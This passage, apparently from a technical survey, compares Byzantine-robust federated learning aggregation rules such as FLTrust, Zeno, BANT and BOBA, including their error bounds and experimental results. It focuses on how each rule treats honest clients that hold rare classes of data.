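The balanced sample gives every honest client the same score, 0.71, so each gets the same weight and the average points exactly in the direction of the honest mean. It does better than the representative sample because the reference only has to separate honest clients from attackers, while the clients supply the proportions. To build a balanced sample, the server must know that the rare class exists and have examples of it.

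### Results on six datasets

Cao and colleagues evaluated FLTrust on five image tasks and one task of recognising people's activities from smartphone sensors. Most tests had 100 clients, but the medical image task had 40 and the activity task had 30. By default, 20% of the clients were attackers and the trusted sample had 100 examples, drawn at random from the clients' clean data. Cao and colleagues gave Krum and the trimmed mean the exact number of attackers, which favoured those rules. These are the error rates on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

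| Rule | No attack | Krum attack | Trim attack | Adaptive, against FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Krum | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Median | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| FLTrust | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The other datasets gave similar results. Under the attacks meant to raise the overall error, FLTrust's error was at most 0.04 above that of plain averaging without an attack. With FLTrust, the backdoor worked on at most 3% of the inputs it targeted, compared with 96% for the trimmed mean and the median on CIFAR-10.

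These are strong results against attackers, but they provide little evidence about honest minority clients, because the tests included hardly any. For most of the image datasets, the experimenters divided the clients into equal-sized groups, one per class. About half of each client's examples came from its group's class, and the rest were spread evenly over the other classes. A representative reference update is about equally similar to all such clients' updates, so the double penalty on small groups cannot appear.

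The activity data are closer to a real test, since each client is one person and people move differently. But for this dataset too, the paper reports only a single error rate for all the test data, with no breakdown by class or client. Without an attack, FLTrust's error on CIFAR-10 was 0.02 higher than plain averaging's, which could mean a 2-point loss in every class or a 20-point loss in just one.

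### The adaptive attack

The adaptive attack assumes an attacker who knows the reference update and every honest client's update. The attacker looks for malicious updates that move the aggregate as far as possible in the wrong direction, which means maximising

$$s^\top(\Delta - \Delta'),$$

where $\Delta$ is the aggregate without the attack, $\Delta'$ is the aggregate with it, and $s$ contains the signs of $\Delta$'s coordinates. Since FLTrust ignores length, only the directions of the malicious updates matter. The attack starts from the Trim attack's directions and improves them in small steps. At each step, it tries a random change to one attacker's update, estimates from it how the objective varies, and adjusts the update accordingly.

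When 20% of the clients were attackers, FLTrust's error under the adaptive attack matched its error under the Trim attack, the adaptive attack's starting point, to two decimal places on all six datasets. The adaptive attack adjusted each malicious update in 100 steps, using one random direction per step, and most of the models had over 100,000 parameters. Cao and colleagues chose these settings so that the attack would converge, and they acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

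The ten-client example shows an attack that the objective doesn't aim for. If an attacker sends (1, -1) instead of (0, -1), its score against the representative reference is 0.49, higher than an honest minority client's 0.27. Two such attackers would outweigh the two minority clients and move the second parameter the wrong way, making the model worse at the rare class. The overall error might hardly change, because the model would still move towards the majority's goal. The balanced reference gives the same attackers a score of zero.

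FLTrust can withstand more attackers than rules that rely on an honest majority, because an update opposed to the reference gets no weight however many clients send it. When the digits were distributed unevenly across clients, it kept a low error under the existing attacks with up to 90% attackers. It tolerated fewer attackers under the adaptive attack, where its error stayed close to that of plain averaging without an attack for up to 40% attackers on the activity data, up to 60% on CIFAR-10 and the fashion images, and over 60% on digits distributed evenly across clients.

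### The convergence theorem

Cao and colleagues also offer a theorem for "an arbitrary number of malicious clients". It covers smooth, strongly convex losses and clients that take one training step per round. With high probability,

$$\lVert w^t - w^* \rVert \le (1-\rho)^t \lVert w^0 - w^* \rVert + \frac{12\alpha\Delta_1}{\rho},$$

$$1-\rho = \sqrt{1-\frac{\mu^2}{4L^2}} + 24\alpha\Delta_2 + 2\alpha L ,$$

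where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are sampling errors that fall as the trusted sample grows.

For the theorem to show that the model approaches the optimum, $1-\rho$ must be less than 1, but it never is. The proof sets $\alpha = \mu/(2L^2)$, so the last term of $1-\rho$ equals $\mu/L$. Even with no sampling error, $1-\rho$ is 1.10 when $\mu/L = 0.1$ and 1.87 when $\mu/L = 1$, and it exceeds 1 for every positive $\mu/L$ up to 1. Other learning rates don't help, because repeating the proof for a general $\alpha$ gives a factor of at least $1 + 1.5\alpha L$. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee convergence, and the case for FLTrust's robustness rests on the experiments.

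No proof could establish the claim for every number of attackers, because it fails when all clients are malicious. Suppose they all send the same update, at almost 90 degrees to the reference. Each update gets a tiny positive trust score, but the server divides by the sum of the scores, so the weights still add up to one. The model then moves the full length of the reference in a direction almost perpendicular to it. Cao and Lai's server avoids this because it rejects such updates with a strict threshold and always includes its own gradient in the average.

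The theorem also assumes that every client's data and the trusted sample are independent draws from the same distribution. An honest client could then have rare data only by chance, so even a corrected proof would not show what happens to a minority client.

### Bending updates towards the reference

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, criticise FLTrust for discarding honest clients whose data make their updates point away from the reference. Their method, BR-DRAG, keeps every client but bends its update towards the reference. If $x_i$ is the cosine without the cut-off, the server replaces client $i$'s update with

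$$v_i = (1-\lambda_i)\frac{\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert}\Delta_i + \lambda_i\Delta_0, \qquad \lambda_i = c\,(1-x_i),$$

and takes the plain average of the $v_i$. In the experiments $c$ was 0.5. An update that agrees perfectly with the reference then stays as it is, except for its length. One at right angles becomes an equal mixture of itself and the reference, and one that points the opposite way turns into the reference.

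With this setting, the part of $v_i$ along the reference is $(1+x_i^2)/2$ times the reference's length, which is at least half whatever the client sends. Attackers therefore can't make the model move almost entirely sideways, as they can under FLTrust. Each attacker can still add a sideways push of up to 0.65 times the reference's length by sending an update at 60 degrees to the reference.

In the ten-client example, suppose the reference is representative and has length 1, like the clients' updates. BR-DRAG moves the model by (0.83, 0.13), which is 0.10 from the honest mean, while FLTrust moves it by (0.92, 0.08), which is 0.21 away. If the trusted sample contains only the common class, BR-DRAG gives (0.85, 0.05). BR-DRAG therefore reduces the harm from a missing class, but it does not help the server tell honest clients from attackers. The minority clients keep half of their influence on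 the second parameter, but so does the attacker, and a second attacker would cancel out the minority's influence entirely.

Xiao and colleagues prove convergence for any share of attackers, even when clients' data differ, and without requiring the loss to be convex. Their assumption about honest clients is milder than FLTrust's, because honest updates must agree with the reference only on average, after weighting by relative length, and an individual honest update may point against it. However, the conditions on $c$ depend on the attackers' share and on how similar their updates are to the reference, neither of which a server would know.

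The experiments had 40 clients, and the server sampled ten per round. Attackers made up 30% of the clients, or 60% in some tests. The trusted sample had 3,000 examples, thirty times FLTrust's default, with equal numbers from each class. When attackers reversed the sign of their updates, BR-DRAG's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 13.4 points higher than FLTrust's in one setting and 9.8 points in another.

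These margins may not apply to the original FLTrust. Xiao and colleagues' formula for their baseline replaces each client's direction with the reference's, whereas FLTrust keeps the client's own. They also ran BR-DRAG with FLTrust's trust scores in place of its own correction, and the correction did better. But the trust-score version divides by the number of clients instead of the sum of the scores, so it takes shorter steps than FLTrust whenever the scores are low.

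The experiments also do not show whether BR-DRAG protects minorities. The clients' data were heavily skewed, but CIFAR-10's classes are equally common overall, and the results give only overall accuracy. In one test, the trusted sample lacked three classes that the clients still had. Accuracy fell but stayed above what FLTrust achieved with a complete sample. Xiao and colleagues do not report recall for the three missing classes, which would have shown whether the clients' data made up for the gap.

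### Another test and two variants

*FLGuard* (2024), which proposes a rival defence, reports less favourable results for a baseline it abbreviates as FLT, presumably FLTrust. On one dataset where clients' data differed, the baseline's accuracy was about 5% in five of the thirteen conditions, between 35% and 53% in three, and about 80% or more in the other five. On a second such dataset, it stayed above 88% in every condition. These failures suggest that the original results may not carry over to other datasets and attacks, though whether they came from attackers gaining weight or honest clients losing it can't be determined from overall accuracy.

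Other variants keep FLTrust's scalar weights but change how the server computes them. According to Xiao and colleagues, *FLTG* (Wen, Ai and colleagues, 2025) first removes updates with negative cosines, as FLTrust does. It then chooses one of the clients as a second reference, to reduce the bias from differences between clients' data, and gives each remaining update a weight that falls as its angle grows. The second reference could help an honest client whose update is at a wide angle to the server's, but not one whose update points against the server's, because that update has already been removed.

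FLEST combines FLTrust's cosine with an anomaly score from k-means clustering, which groups similar updates. It adjusts the balance between the two during training. Because the anomaly score compares clients with one another, it may lower the weight of an honest minority client even when the trusted sample includes that client's class.

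## How does the server judge updates by their effect on a held-out sample?

A server with a trusted sample can directly check whether a client's update would improve the model, whereas FLTrust and similar methods only compare the directions of updates. The server applies the update to a copy of the model and measures how the loss on the trusted sample changes. It can also run this test on the sum of several clients' updates, which is useful under secure aggregation, where cryptography reveals only such sums.

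### Zeno

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, used this test to rank clients. If $\ell_0$ is the loss on the trusted sample, client $i$'s score is

$$s_i = \ell_0(w) - \ell_0(w+\eta\Delta_i) - \rho\lVert\Delta_i\rVert^2 .$$

The first two terms give the fall in loss after a trial step of size $\eta$. The last term penalizes long updates, because a short update does little harm even if it is malicious. The server removes the $b$ clients with the lowest scores and averages the rest, where $b$ must be at least the number of attackers. In each round, it draws new trusted records after the updates arrive, so attackers can't tailor their updates to those records.

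Xie and colleagues tested Zeno on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients and only four trusted images per round. With 12 faulty clients, Zeno was the only rule that converged in every experiment.

In the ten-client example, suppose the trusted sample has the same mix of classes as the honest clients. For a small step, the fall in loss is proportional to the inner product of the update with (0.78, 0.22). This product is 0.78 for a majority client, 0.22 for a minority client and -0.22 for the attacker. All the updates have the same length, so the penalty doesn't affect the ranking.

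| Clients removed | Who they are | Resulting move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the attacker | (0.78, 0.22) |
| 2 | the attacker and one minority client | (0.875, 0.125) |
| 3 | the attacker and both minority clients | (1, 0) |

Multi-Krum gives the same three results without any trusted data, but it fails when a second attacker also sends (0, -1). In that case, Zeno with $b=2$ removes both attackers and recovers the honest mean.

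An overestimate of $b$ harms the minority first because a client's gain depends on the size of its group. If different groups' updates have the same length and are at right angles, a client's gain equals its group's share of the trusted sample. Zeno therefore ranks honest clients by how common their data are, and once it has removed the attackers, it starts removing clients from the smallest group. If the sample had equal numbers of both classes, every honest client would have a gain of 0.5, and the extra removals would be random among honest clients.

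Overestimating $b$ is the cautious choice, since the guarantee fails if $b$ is too small. Even a correct $b$ can harm the minority, because the server removes $b$ clients whatever they send. If the attacker sends (1, 0), like a majority client, Zeno with $b=1$ removes an honest minority client instead, and the model moves by (0.89, 0.11).

The theory shows a similar cost. When clients' data differ, Xie and colleagues bound the average squared gradient by a term that shrinks over time plus terms of order

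$$\frac{b}{n} + \frac{b^2(n-f)}{n^2(n-b)} .$$

These terms do not shrink with more training. With ten clients and one attacker, they add up to 0.11 for $b=1$ and 0.42 for $b=3$, ignoring constant factors. The result also assumes that the server holds the entire dataset, which a federated server does not. The assumption fits volunteer computing, where a coordinator hands out parts of its own data.

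In *Trial and Trust*, Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2025) found an error in the proof. The proof treats the loss on the trusted sample as an unbiased estimate of the true loss at the new model, but the estimate is biased because the server used that same sample to choose the updates that produced the model.

The error affects the choice of sample size. Xie and colleagues infer from their theorem that a single trusted record per round would be enough, because the convergence rate doesn't depend on how noisy the sample is. In the ten-client example, a random sample of four records includes none from the rare class in 37% of rounds. In those rounds the minority clients and the attacker all have a gain of zero, so Zeno can't tell them apart.

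### Zeno++

In asynchronous training, the server applies each update as soon as it arrives, so it has no set of updates to rank. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Zeno++*, replaced the ranking with a fixed threshold. To save computation, they also replaced the trial step with its first-order approximation, an inner product with a reference update $\Delta_0$ that the server refreshes only occasionally. The server rescales the client's update to the length of $\Delta_0$ and accepts it if

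$$\eta\langle\Delta_0,\Delta_i\rangle - \rho\lVert\Delta_i\rVert^2 \ge -\eta\epsilon ,$$

where $\epsilon$ sets how much apparent harm the server tolerates. Since the two vectors now have the same length, this is a test of the cosine between them:

$$\cos(\Delta_0,\Delta_i) \ge \frac{\rho}{\eta} - \frac{\epsilon}{\lVert\Delta_0\rVert^2} .$$

In the experiments, the right-hand side was $0.02 - 0.1/\lVert\Delta_0\rVert^2$. Zeno++ is thus closer to FLTrust than to Zeno, except that every accepted update counts in full, which helps minority clients. In the ten-client example, their cosine with a representative reference is 0.27 and the attacker's is -0.27, while the threshold is -0.13. The server therefore accepts all nine honest clients and gives them equal influence. It also doesn't need to guess the number of attackers.

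The test was much less accurate on real updates. Xie and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with ten clients and 2,500 trusted images. Zeno++ filtered out most harmful updates but also rejected about half of the honest ones, even though the clients held random shares of the data and none was unusual. The rejected honest updates all had a cosine below 0.02 with the reference, probably because of noise in small batches and delays between computing an update and applying it. Random rejections mainly slow training, but with label skew the same clients might fail the test round after round.

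### Rejection by error rate and by loss

Fang and colleagues proposed two further rules in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019). Error Rate based Rejection removes the clients whose models most increase the global model's error rate on a validation set. Loss Function based Rejection uses the loss instead. The server then applies an ordinary robust rule, such as the median, to the remaining clients. Fang and colleagues concluded that new defences were still needed against their attacks. Bao and He later compared BOBA with the loss-based rule.

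The server can measure a client's effect on the global model by comparing the aggregate with and without that client. This can make a minority client appear harmful even when the sample is representative. With plain averaging over all ten clients, the first-order gain is 0.57. It would be 0.65 without the attacker and 0.60 without one minority client. Removing the minority client raises the average because its own gain is only 0.22, so the server would remove it next after the attacker.

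The error rate is also a coarse measure. On 100 validation examples, it can change only in steps of one percentage point, and one client's update among a hundred will often change no predictions. The loss responds to smaller changes, so it produces fewer ties.

### ByGARS

Regatti, Chen and Gupta (2020), in *ByGARS*, let the server learn a reputation $q_i$ for each client instead of removing any. The server looks for the reputations that minimise

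$$\ell_0\Big(w+\eta\sum_i q_i\Delta_i\Big)$$

on a small auxiliary dataset. In each round, it starts from the previous reputations, takes a trial step with them, and adjusts them to reduce the loss. It repeats this several times before it updates the model. A cheaper version, ByGARS++, skips the trial steps and keeps a running average of each update's inner product with the reference:

$$q_i \leftarrow (1-\alpha)q_i + \alpha\langle\Delta_i,\Delta_0\rangle ,$$

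where $\alpha$ sets how quickly the reputation changes.

A client's reputation can be negative, in which case the server reverses its update. This lets the server use updates from attackers that flip the sign of honest updates. In a test with eight clients and 250 auxiliary images, the model did as well when all eight clients flipped the sign of their updates as when none did. In the ten-client example, the reputations settle at 0.78, 0.22 and -0.22 if the updates stay the same. The attacker's reversed update then supplies a third of the model's movement towards the rare class.

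But if an honest client's update points against the reference, reversing it is worse than excluding it. Suppose all ten clients are honest, and the one that sends (0, -1) holds a second rare class. The honest mean is (0.7, 0.1), so this client's reputation is -0.1 even with a representative sample. The server would then train the model away from this client's data. The variant of FLTrust that kept negative cosines had a similar problem.

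Regatti and colleagues' experiments would not have shown this harm, because they divided the data uniformly between clients. Their convergence proof covers strongly convex losses and attackers that multiply an honest gradient by a random factor whose distribution stays the same throughout training. It does not cover attacks such as A Little Is Enough, which defeated ByGARS++ when half of the clients were attackers.

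### BANT and AutoBANT

Molodtsov and colleagues returned to actual trial steps but replaced Zeno's ranking with graded weights. Their method, BANT, computes the fall in loss $\theta_i = \ell_0(w)-\ell_0(w+\eta\Delta_i)$ and updates client $i$'s weight to

$$\omega_i^t = (1-\beta)\,\omega_i^{t-1} + \beta\,\frac{\max(\theta_i,0)}{\sum_j\max(\theta_j,0)} .$$

The server uses the old weight so that an honest client doesn't lose its influence after one noisy update. This could also let an attacker benefit from past good behaviour, so the server ignores any client whose current update raises the loss. BANT needs only one honest client and no estimate of the number of attackers.

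For a small step and $\beta=1$, the two minority clients together get 7.5% of the weight, the same as under FLTrust, because their small number again reduces their share twice.

Longer steps make this worse. Suppose the trusted loss is bowl-shaped, with its minimum at (0.78, 0.22) and a curvature of 1 in every direction. A trial step of size $\eta$ towards the rare class lowers the loss by $0.22\eta - \eta^2/2$. At $\eta=0.4$, the minority's combined weight is 1%. Above 0.44 it is zero, because each minority update applied alone overshoots and raises the loss. Majority updates still lower the loss up to $\eta=1.56$. A client that trains for many local steps between rounds sends a long update, so an honest minority client that does this can fail the test.

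AutoBANT avoids this by testing combinations of updates. It looks for non-negative weights that add up to one and minimise

$$\ell_0\Big(w+\eta\sum_i\omega_i\Delta_i\Big).$$

With the same bowl-shaped loss and $\eta=1$, the best solution gives the minority its fair share of 22% and the attacker nothing. But for steps shorter than 0.56, it gives all the weight to the majority, because a short step reduces the loss fastest in the majority's direction. BANT therefore tends to lose minority clients when steps are long, and AutoBANT when they are short. A minority may regain its weight in later rounds, because the rare class makes up more of the remaining loss as the model learns the common one. This also applies to FLTrust, since its reference update changes with the model.

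The convergence theorems do not establish how much protection a minority gets. They assume that each honest gradient's squared distance from the honest mean is at most $\delta_1$ plus $\delta_2$ times the mean's squared length, with $\delta_2$ at most about 1/12, and their bound on the final error includes $3\delta_1$. For the minority clients in the example, $\delta_1$ would have to be at least 1.15. The theorem would then guarantee only an average squared gradient of about 3.5, which is larger than the 0.65 before training.

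Molodtsov and colleagues also tested their methods on private electrocardiograms from five hospitals, with 10,000 to 20,000 records each. They used 100 recordings from a public dataset as the trusted sample. The table shows F1 scores for detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. F1 combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. In inner product manipulation, attackers send the mean of the honest clients' updates multiplied by a negative number. SimBANT weights each client by how closely its model's predictions on the trusted sample match those of a model trained by the server.

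| Rule | No attack | Flipped labels, 60% attackers | Inner product manipulation, 80% | A Little Is Enough, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Zeno | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| FLTrust | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| BANT | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| AutoBANT | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| SimBANT | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

Molodtsov and colleagues attribute FLTrust's failures to its reliance on an honest majority, but FLTrust doesn't assume one, and it did well with 60% attackers in the flipped-label test. It may have failed because a reference update computed from 100 recordings made elsewhere gives a poor direction for these hospitals. AutoBANT's weaker results probably come from its solver, which leaves attackers with small but non-zero weights.

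The F1 score is more informative than accuracy for a rare condition, and the paper gives separate results for four heart abnormalities. It doesn't break the results down by hospital, so readers can't tell whether an honest hospital with unusual patients lost influence.

### Computing cost and sample noise

For small steps, the fall in loss is roughly the cosine between the update and the reference multiplied by their lengths, so a trial step measures almost the same thing as a comparison of directions. FLTrust discards the lengths. With a longer trial step, the server can also detect an update that points the right way but goes too far, which it can't detect from the cosine. This protects the model but disadvantages minority clients, as seen in BANT.

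Trial steps need more computation as the number of clients grows. FLTrust's server trains once on the trusted sample and then computes one inner product per client, while Zeno's must run every client's trial model on the sample. With 20 clients and four images, Zeno runs the current model and 20 trial models on each image, which makes 84 single-image evaluations per round. Xie and colleagues compare this with the 190 pairwise distances Krum computes. With 100 clients and 100 images, Zeno would make 10,100 evaluations.

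With few clients, this difference hardly matters. On the data from five hospitals, a round without attackers took 12% longer with BANT than with no defence, 22% longer with Zeno and about 50% longer with AutoBANT or FLTrust. ByGARS++ adds almost no delay, because the server can update the reputations while the clients compute.

Both approaches work less well if a small sample misses a class or represents it badly. Zeno draws fresh samples, so these errors can average out over many rounds, but a server with one fixed sample repeats them. *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov, 2026) measures the effect of sample size in a successor to BANT, under a label-flipping attack by 60% of clients. The best accuracy during training was about 84% for all sample sizes from 100 to 2,000 trusted images. But accuracy in the last round was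 only 62% to 68% with 1,000 images or fewer, compared with about 84% with 1,500 or more. A server needs reliable held-out data to recognise the best round and stop there.

### Results as label skew grows

Grad-BANT, by Shestakov and colleagues, replaces the trial step with an inner product minus a penalty on length, much like the score in Zeno++. Clients compress their updates with a random projection that approximately preserves inner products, so the server can compute the scores from shorter messages.

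Shestakov and colleagues ran the experiments on CIFAR-10 with ten clients and compressed each update to half its size. A smaller value of the parameter $\alpha$ makes class proportions and dataset sizes more uneven across clients. The table shows the best test accuracy.

| Attack | Even split | α = 1.0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.910 | 0.896 | 0.872 | 0.842 |
| Flipped labels, 60% attackers | 0.862 | 0.857 | 0.782 | 0.742 |
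| Reversed signs, 60% | 0.878 | 0.871 | 0.832 | 0.753 |
| Inner product manipulation, 70% | 0.827 | 0.826 | 0.699 | 0.669 |

Shestakov and colleagues call the method highly robust to these differences. The most uneven split lowered accuracy by 6.8 percentage points without an attack and by 15.8 under inner product manipulation. False rejection could explain the larger loss, since the server may exclude honest clients with unusual data along with the attackers. But seven of the ten clients in that test were attackers, and with such uneven data, the three honest clients may have held few examples of some classes. In that case, even a perfect defence would have lost accuracy. Comparing the result with plain averaging over the three honest clients would have separated the two causes, as would counting the honest updates that the server rejected.

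Like the papers on Zeno, Zeno++ and ByGARS, this one gives accuracy only for the whole test set. *FedAA* (He, Chen and Zhang, 2024) compares results across clients, measuring fairness by the standard deviation of test performance. A reinforcement-learning program chooses the clients' weights, and its reward is the combined model's accuracy on a balanced validation set, for example 100 images of each digit. The paper reports better robustness than earlier methods and comparable fairness.

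The balanced set favors weights that serve every class, but the program can only weight clients that pass an earlier filter. This filter keeps a fixed percentage of clients, those with the smallest total distance to the others. In the ten-client example, keeping 90% removes only the attacker, while keeping 70% removes both minority clients too. He and colleagues acknowledge that keeping more clients helps fairness but risks admitting attackers. Their fairness measure, the standard deviation, is small even when a model serves all clients equally badly, and it doesn't identify which clients do worst.

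## How can a reference for each class keep clients that hold few classes?

When the server uses a single reference update, a client that holds only a rare class scores poorly even if the trusted sample is representative, because the reference comes mostly from common-class data. In BOBA, Bao and He's method, the server computes a separate reference for each class and checks whether some mixture of classes could have produced a client's update. A client that holds only one rare class can pass this test as easily as a client that holds every class.

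### Honest updates as mixtures of classes

Under label skew, clients differ only in how much of each class they hold. If a client takes one gradient step per round, its update is an average over its records, so the expected update is a mixture of the classes' updates:

$$\mathbb{E}\Delta_i = \sum_{z=1}^{c} p_{iz}\, r_z , \qquad p_{iz}\ge 0, \qquad \sum_{z=1}^{c} p_{iz} = 1 .$$

Here $c$ is the number of classes, $p_{iz}$ is the share of class $z$ in client $i$'s data, and $r_z$ is the expected update from data of class $z$ alone. The possible mixtures form a simplex with one corner per class, which is a line segment for two classes and a triangle for three. In the ten-client example, the corners are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A client with 70% common and 30% rare data would send (0.7, 0.3).

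Real updates scatter around the simplex because each client has a limited number of records. Bao and He examined honest updates from a handwritten-digit model with about 200,000 parameters. When the clients held different digits, most of the variation between their updates lay in nine directions, as the formula predicts for ten classes. When the clients held similar data, no directions stood out. When clients took several local steps, the formula was no longer exact, but the updates still lay near a low-dimensional subspace.

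*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Data via Gradient Splitting* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) attributes the failure of robust rules to the large number of dimensions and the differences between honest gradients. Knowing the subspace helps the server with the first problem, because an attacker can then push the model in only nine directions instead of 200,000. *SpectralKrum* also relies on honest updates lying near a low-dimensional subspace, and combines this with nearest-neighbour selection.

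### Fitting the subspace

The server's first task is to find the flat surface that contains the simplex, which is a line for two classes and a plane for three. An ordinary least-squares fit is easy to corrupt. In an example from Bao and He, $n$ honest updates lie on the horizontal axis between -1 and 1, and a single attacker at $(100n, 100n)$ tilts the fitted line to about 45 degrees. BOBA therefore ignores the $f$ updates that fit worst, where $f$ is the number of attackers the server allows for:

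$$\min_{\mathcal{P}} \; \min_{|S| = n-f} \; \sum_{i\in S} \lVert \Delta_i - \Pi_{\mathcal{P}}(\Delta_i) \rVert^2 .$$

The surface $\mathcal{P}$ has $c-1$ dimensions, and $\Pi_{\mathcal{P}}(\Delta_i)$ is the point on it closest to client $i$'s update. The server starts with the surface through the class references from its trusted data. It selects the $n-f$ updates closest to the surface, refits the surface to them, and repeats until the selection stops changing. This took three to five fits per round on average in the main experiments.

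Next, the server replaces every update with its closest point on the surface. This includes the $f$ updates it ignored during the fit, so those clients still contribute to the average.

In the ten-client example with $f=1$, the server finds the line through (1, 0) and (0, 1), which contains all nine honest updates. The point on this line closest to the attacker's update, (0, -1), is (1, 0). The attacker wanted to damage the rare class, but its projected update is the same as a majority client's.

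### Estimating each client's classes

Projection alone doesn't stop an attacker that sends a very long update along the surface. The server therefore estimates the class shares that would explain each update, by solving

$$\sum_{z=1}^{c} \hat p_{iz}\, \Pi_{\mathcal{P}}(\hat r_z) = \Pi_{\mathcal{P}}(\Delta_i), \qquad \sum_{z=1}^{c} \hat p_{iz} = 1 ,$$

where $\hat r_z$ is the reference computed from the trusted examples of class $z$. No real dataset has a negative share of a class, but estimation errors can produce slightly negative values for an honest client that lacks a class. The server accepts a client if its lowest share is at least $p_{\min}$, which was -0.5 in the main experiments. If this rule accepts $n-f$ clients or fewer, the server instead keeps the $n-f$ clients whose lowest shares are highest. It then takes the plain average of the accepted projections.

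The table shows what different attackers achieve in the ten-client example. The honest mean is (0.78, 0.22).

| Attacker sends | Projection | Estimated shares (common, rare) | Accepted? | Model moves by | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, -1) | (1, 0) | 1, 0 | yes | (0.80, 0.20) | 0.03 |
| (1, -1) | (1.5, -0.5) | 1.5, -0.5 | yes | (0.85, 0.15) | 0.10 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0, 1 | yes | (0.70, 0.30) | 0.11 |
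| (3, -3) | (3.5, -2.5) | 3.5, -2.5 | no | (0.78, 0.22) | 0 |

With BOBA, the two minority clients get 20% of the weight against the original attacker, close to their fair share of 22%. FLTrust gave them 7.5% with a representative sample. BOBA does better because it uses the references only to decide which clients to accept, then counts every accepted client equally. For the same reason, the trusted sample doesn't need the right class proportions.

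The method requires the server to see each update separately, so it does not work under secure aggregation. It also lets the server estimate which classes each client holds, and a hospital might prefer to keep that private.

### The error bound

Bao and He prove that, with high probability, the distance between BOBA's average $\hat\Delta$ and the expected honest mean $\bar\Delta$ is at most

$$A\,\epsilon + 2\beta\,(1 + c\,|p_{\min}|)\,(\delta_s + \sqrt{c}\,\epsilon_s), \qquad A = 1 + 2\sqrt{|\mathcal{H}|\left(\frac{\delta^2}{\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{n-2f}\right)} .$$

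The symbols $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon_s$ measure the sampling noise in the clients' updates and in the class references, respectively. The symbol $\delta$ is the largest distance from the honest mean to a client's expected update, $\delta_s$ is the largest distance from the honest mean to a corner, and $\beta$ is the share of attackers. The symbol $\sigma$ measures the spread of the honest updates in the direction where they spread least, for the least favourable choice of $n-2f$ honest clients.

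With unlimited data, the noise vanishes and the bound becomes $2\beta(1+c|p_{\min}|)\delta_s$. This bound is proportional to the share of attackers, as is the error from attackers that copy honest clients, which no unbiased rule can avoid. Bao and He call this property optimal order robustness. A rule that has it makes no error when there is neither noise nor an attacker. The median and Krum can still make errors in that case because they follow the larger group.

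The order is optimal, but the constant can be large. With ten classes and $p_{\min}=-0.5$, the factor $1+c|p_{\min}|$ is 6, and attackers can exploit the test's tolerance for negative shares. Suppose 100 honest clients hold ten digits in equal amounts overall, and 15 attackers each send an update that implies a share of -0.5 for the digit 9. All the attackers pass the test, and the average share of that digit falls from 10% to 2.2%. In the ten-client example, one attacker can cause an error of at most 0.18, by sending (-0.5, 1.5), while the bound is 0.44.

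The noise term in the bound is larger when one class is rare. Bao and He treat its multiplier $A$ as roughly constant as the federation grows, which assumes that every group grows too. Suppose there are 100 honest clients, each holding one of two classes, and 15 attackers, with $f=15$. Then $A$ is 4.1 if 50 clients hold each class, and 18 if only 16 hold the rarer one. The actual error may not grow this much, because the bound is only an upper limit, but the bound gives less assurance for the smaller group.

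The proof also assumes that every honest client passes the share test. The error in a client's estimated shares grows with the noise in its update, so clients with little data are more likely to fail the test. The error is also larger when the classes have similar references, because the server can then hardly tell one mixture of classes from another.

If the bound holds in every round and the loss is smooth and strongly convex, the model approaches a point whose distance from the optimum is at most $2/\mu$ times the bound, where $\mu$ is the minimum curvature. Unlike the theorem for FLTrust, this one guarantees progress towards the optimum.

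### How large must a group be?

If each client holds one class, BOBA needs more than $f$ honest holders of every class because of how it fits the surface. The fit ignores $f$ updates, so it could ignore every honest holder of a class that has $f$ or fewer. The surface would then have room for another direction, which attackers could supply. If every class has more than $f$ honest holders, at least one from each class remains whichever updates the fit ignores, and without noise the honest clients determine the surface. Since $f$ must be at least the number of attackers, the honest holders of each class must outnumber the attackers.

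Formally, the expected updates of any $n-2f$ honest clients must span all $c-1$ dimensions. This condition is equivalent to the informal one when $f$ equals the real number of attackers, and stricter when $f$ is larger.

Adding a second attacker that sends (0, -1) violates the condition in the ten-client example. With eleven clients and $f=2$, two lines each fit nine updates perfectly. One passes through the updates of the majority and the minority, and the other through those of the majority and the attackers. Projecting the minority's updates onto the second line would move them to (1, 0), so the rare class would have no influence.

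BOBA would still choose correctly here, because it starts from the line through the trusted references. The nine updates closest to that line are the honest ones, so the line doesn't change, and the model moves by (0.82, 0.18). The theorem accounts for this starting point only by assuming that the final fit is reasonably good. With real data, the starting surface comes from a few noisy examples, and attackers might be able to pull the fit away from it.

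The server also has to choose $f$. In tests on news articles, Bao and He found that underestimating the number of attackers ruined the model, while overestimating it did little harm unless $f$ was far too large, such as 100 out of 160 clients. They recommend a moderately high value. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* proves that, for a different algorithm, an underestimate can make the results arbitrarily bad.

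A high $f$ can leave minorities unprotected, because each increase raises the number of clients that must hold a class for it to be protected. A disease treated at 18 hospitals is covered with $f=16$ but not with $f=20$. Those tests could not show this problem because the news data had four topics of equal size, each held by far more than 18 clients.

### Experiments with label skew

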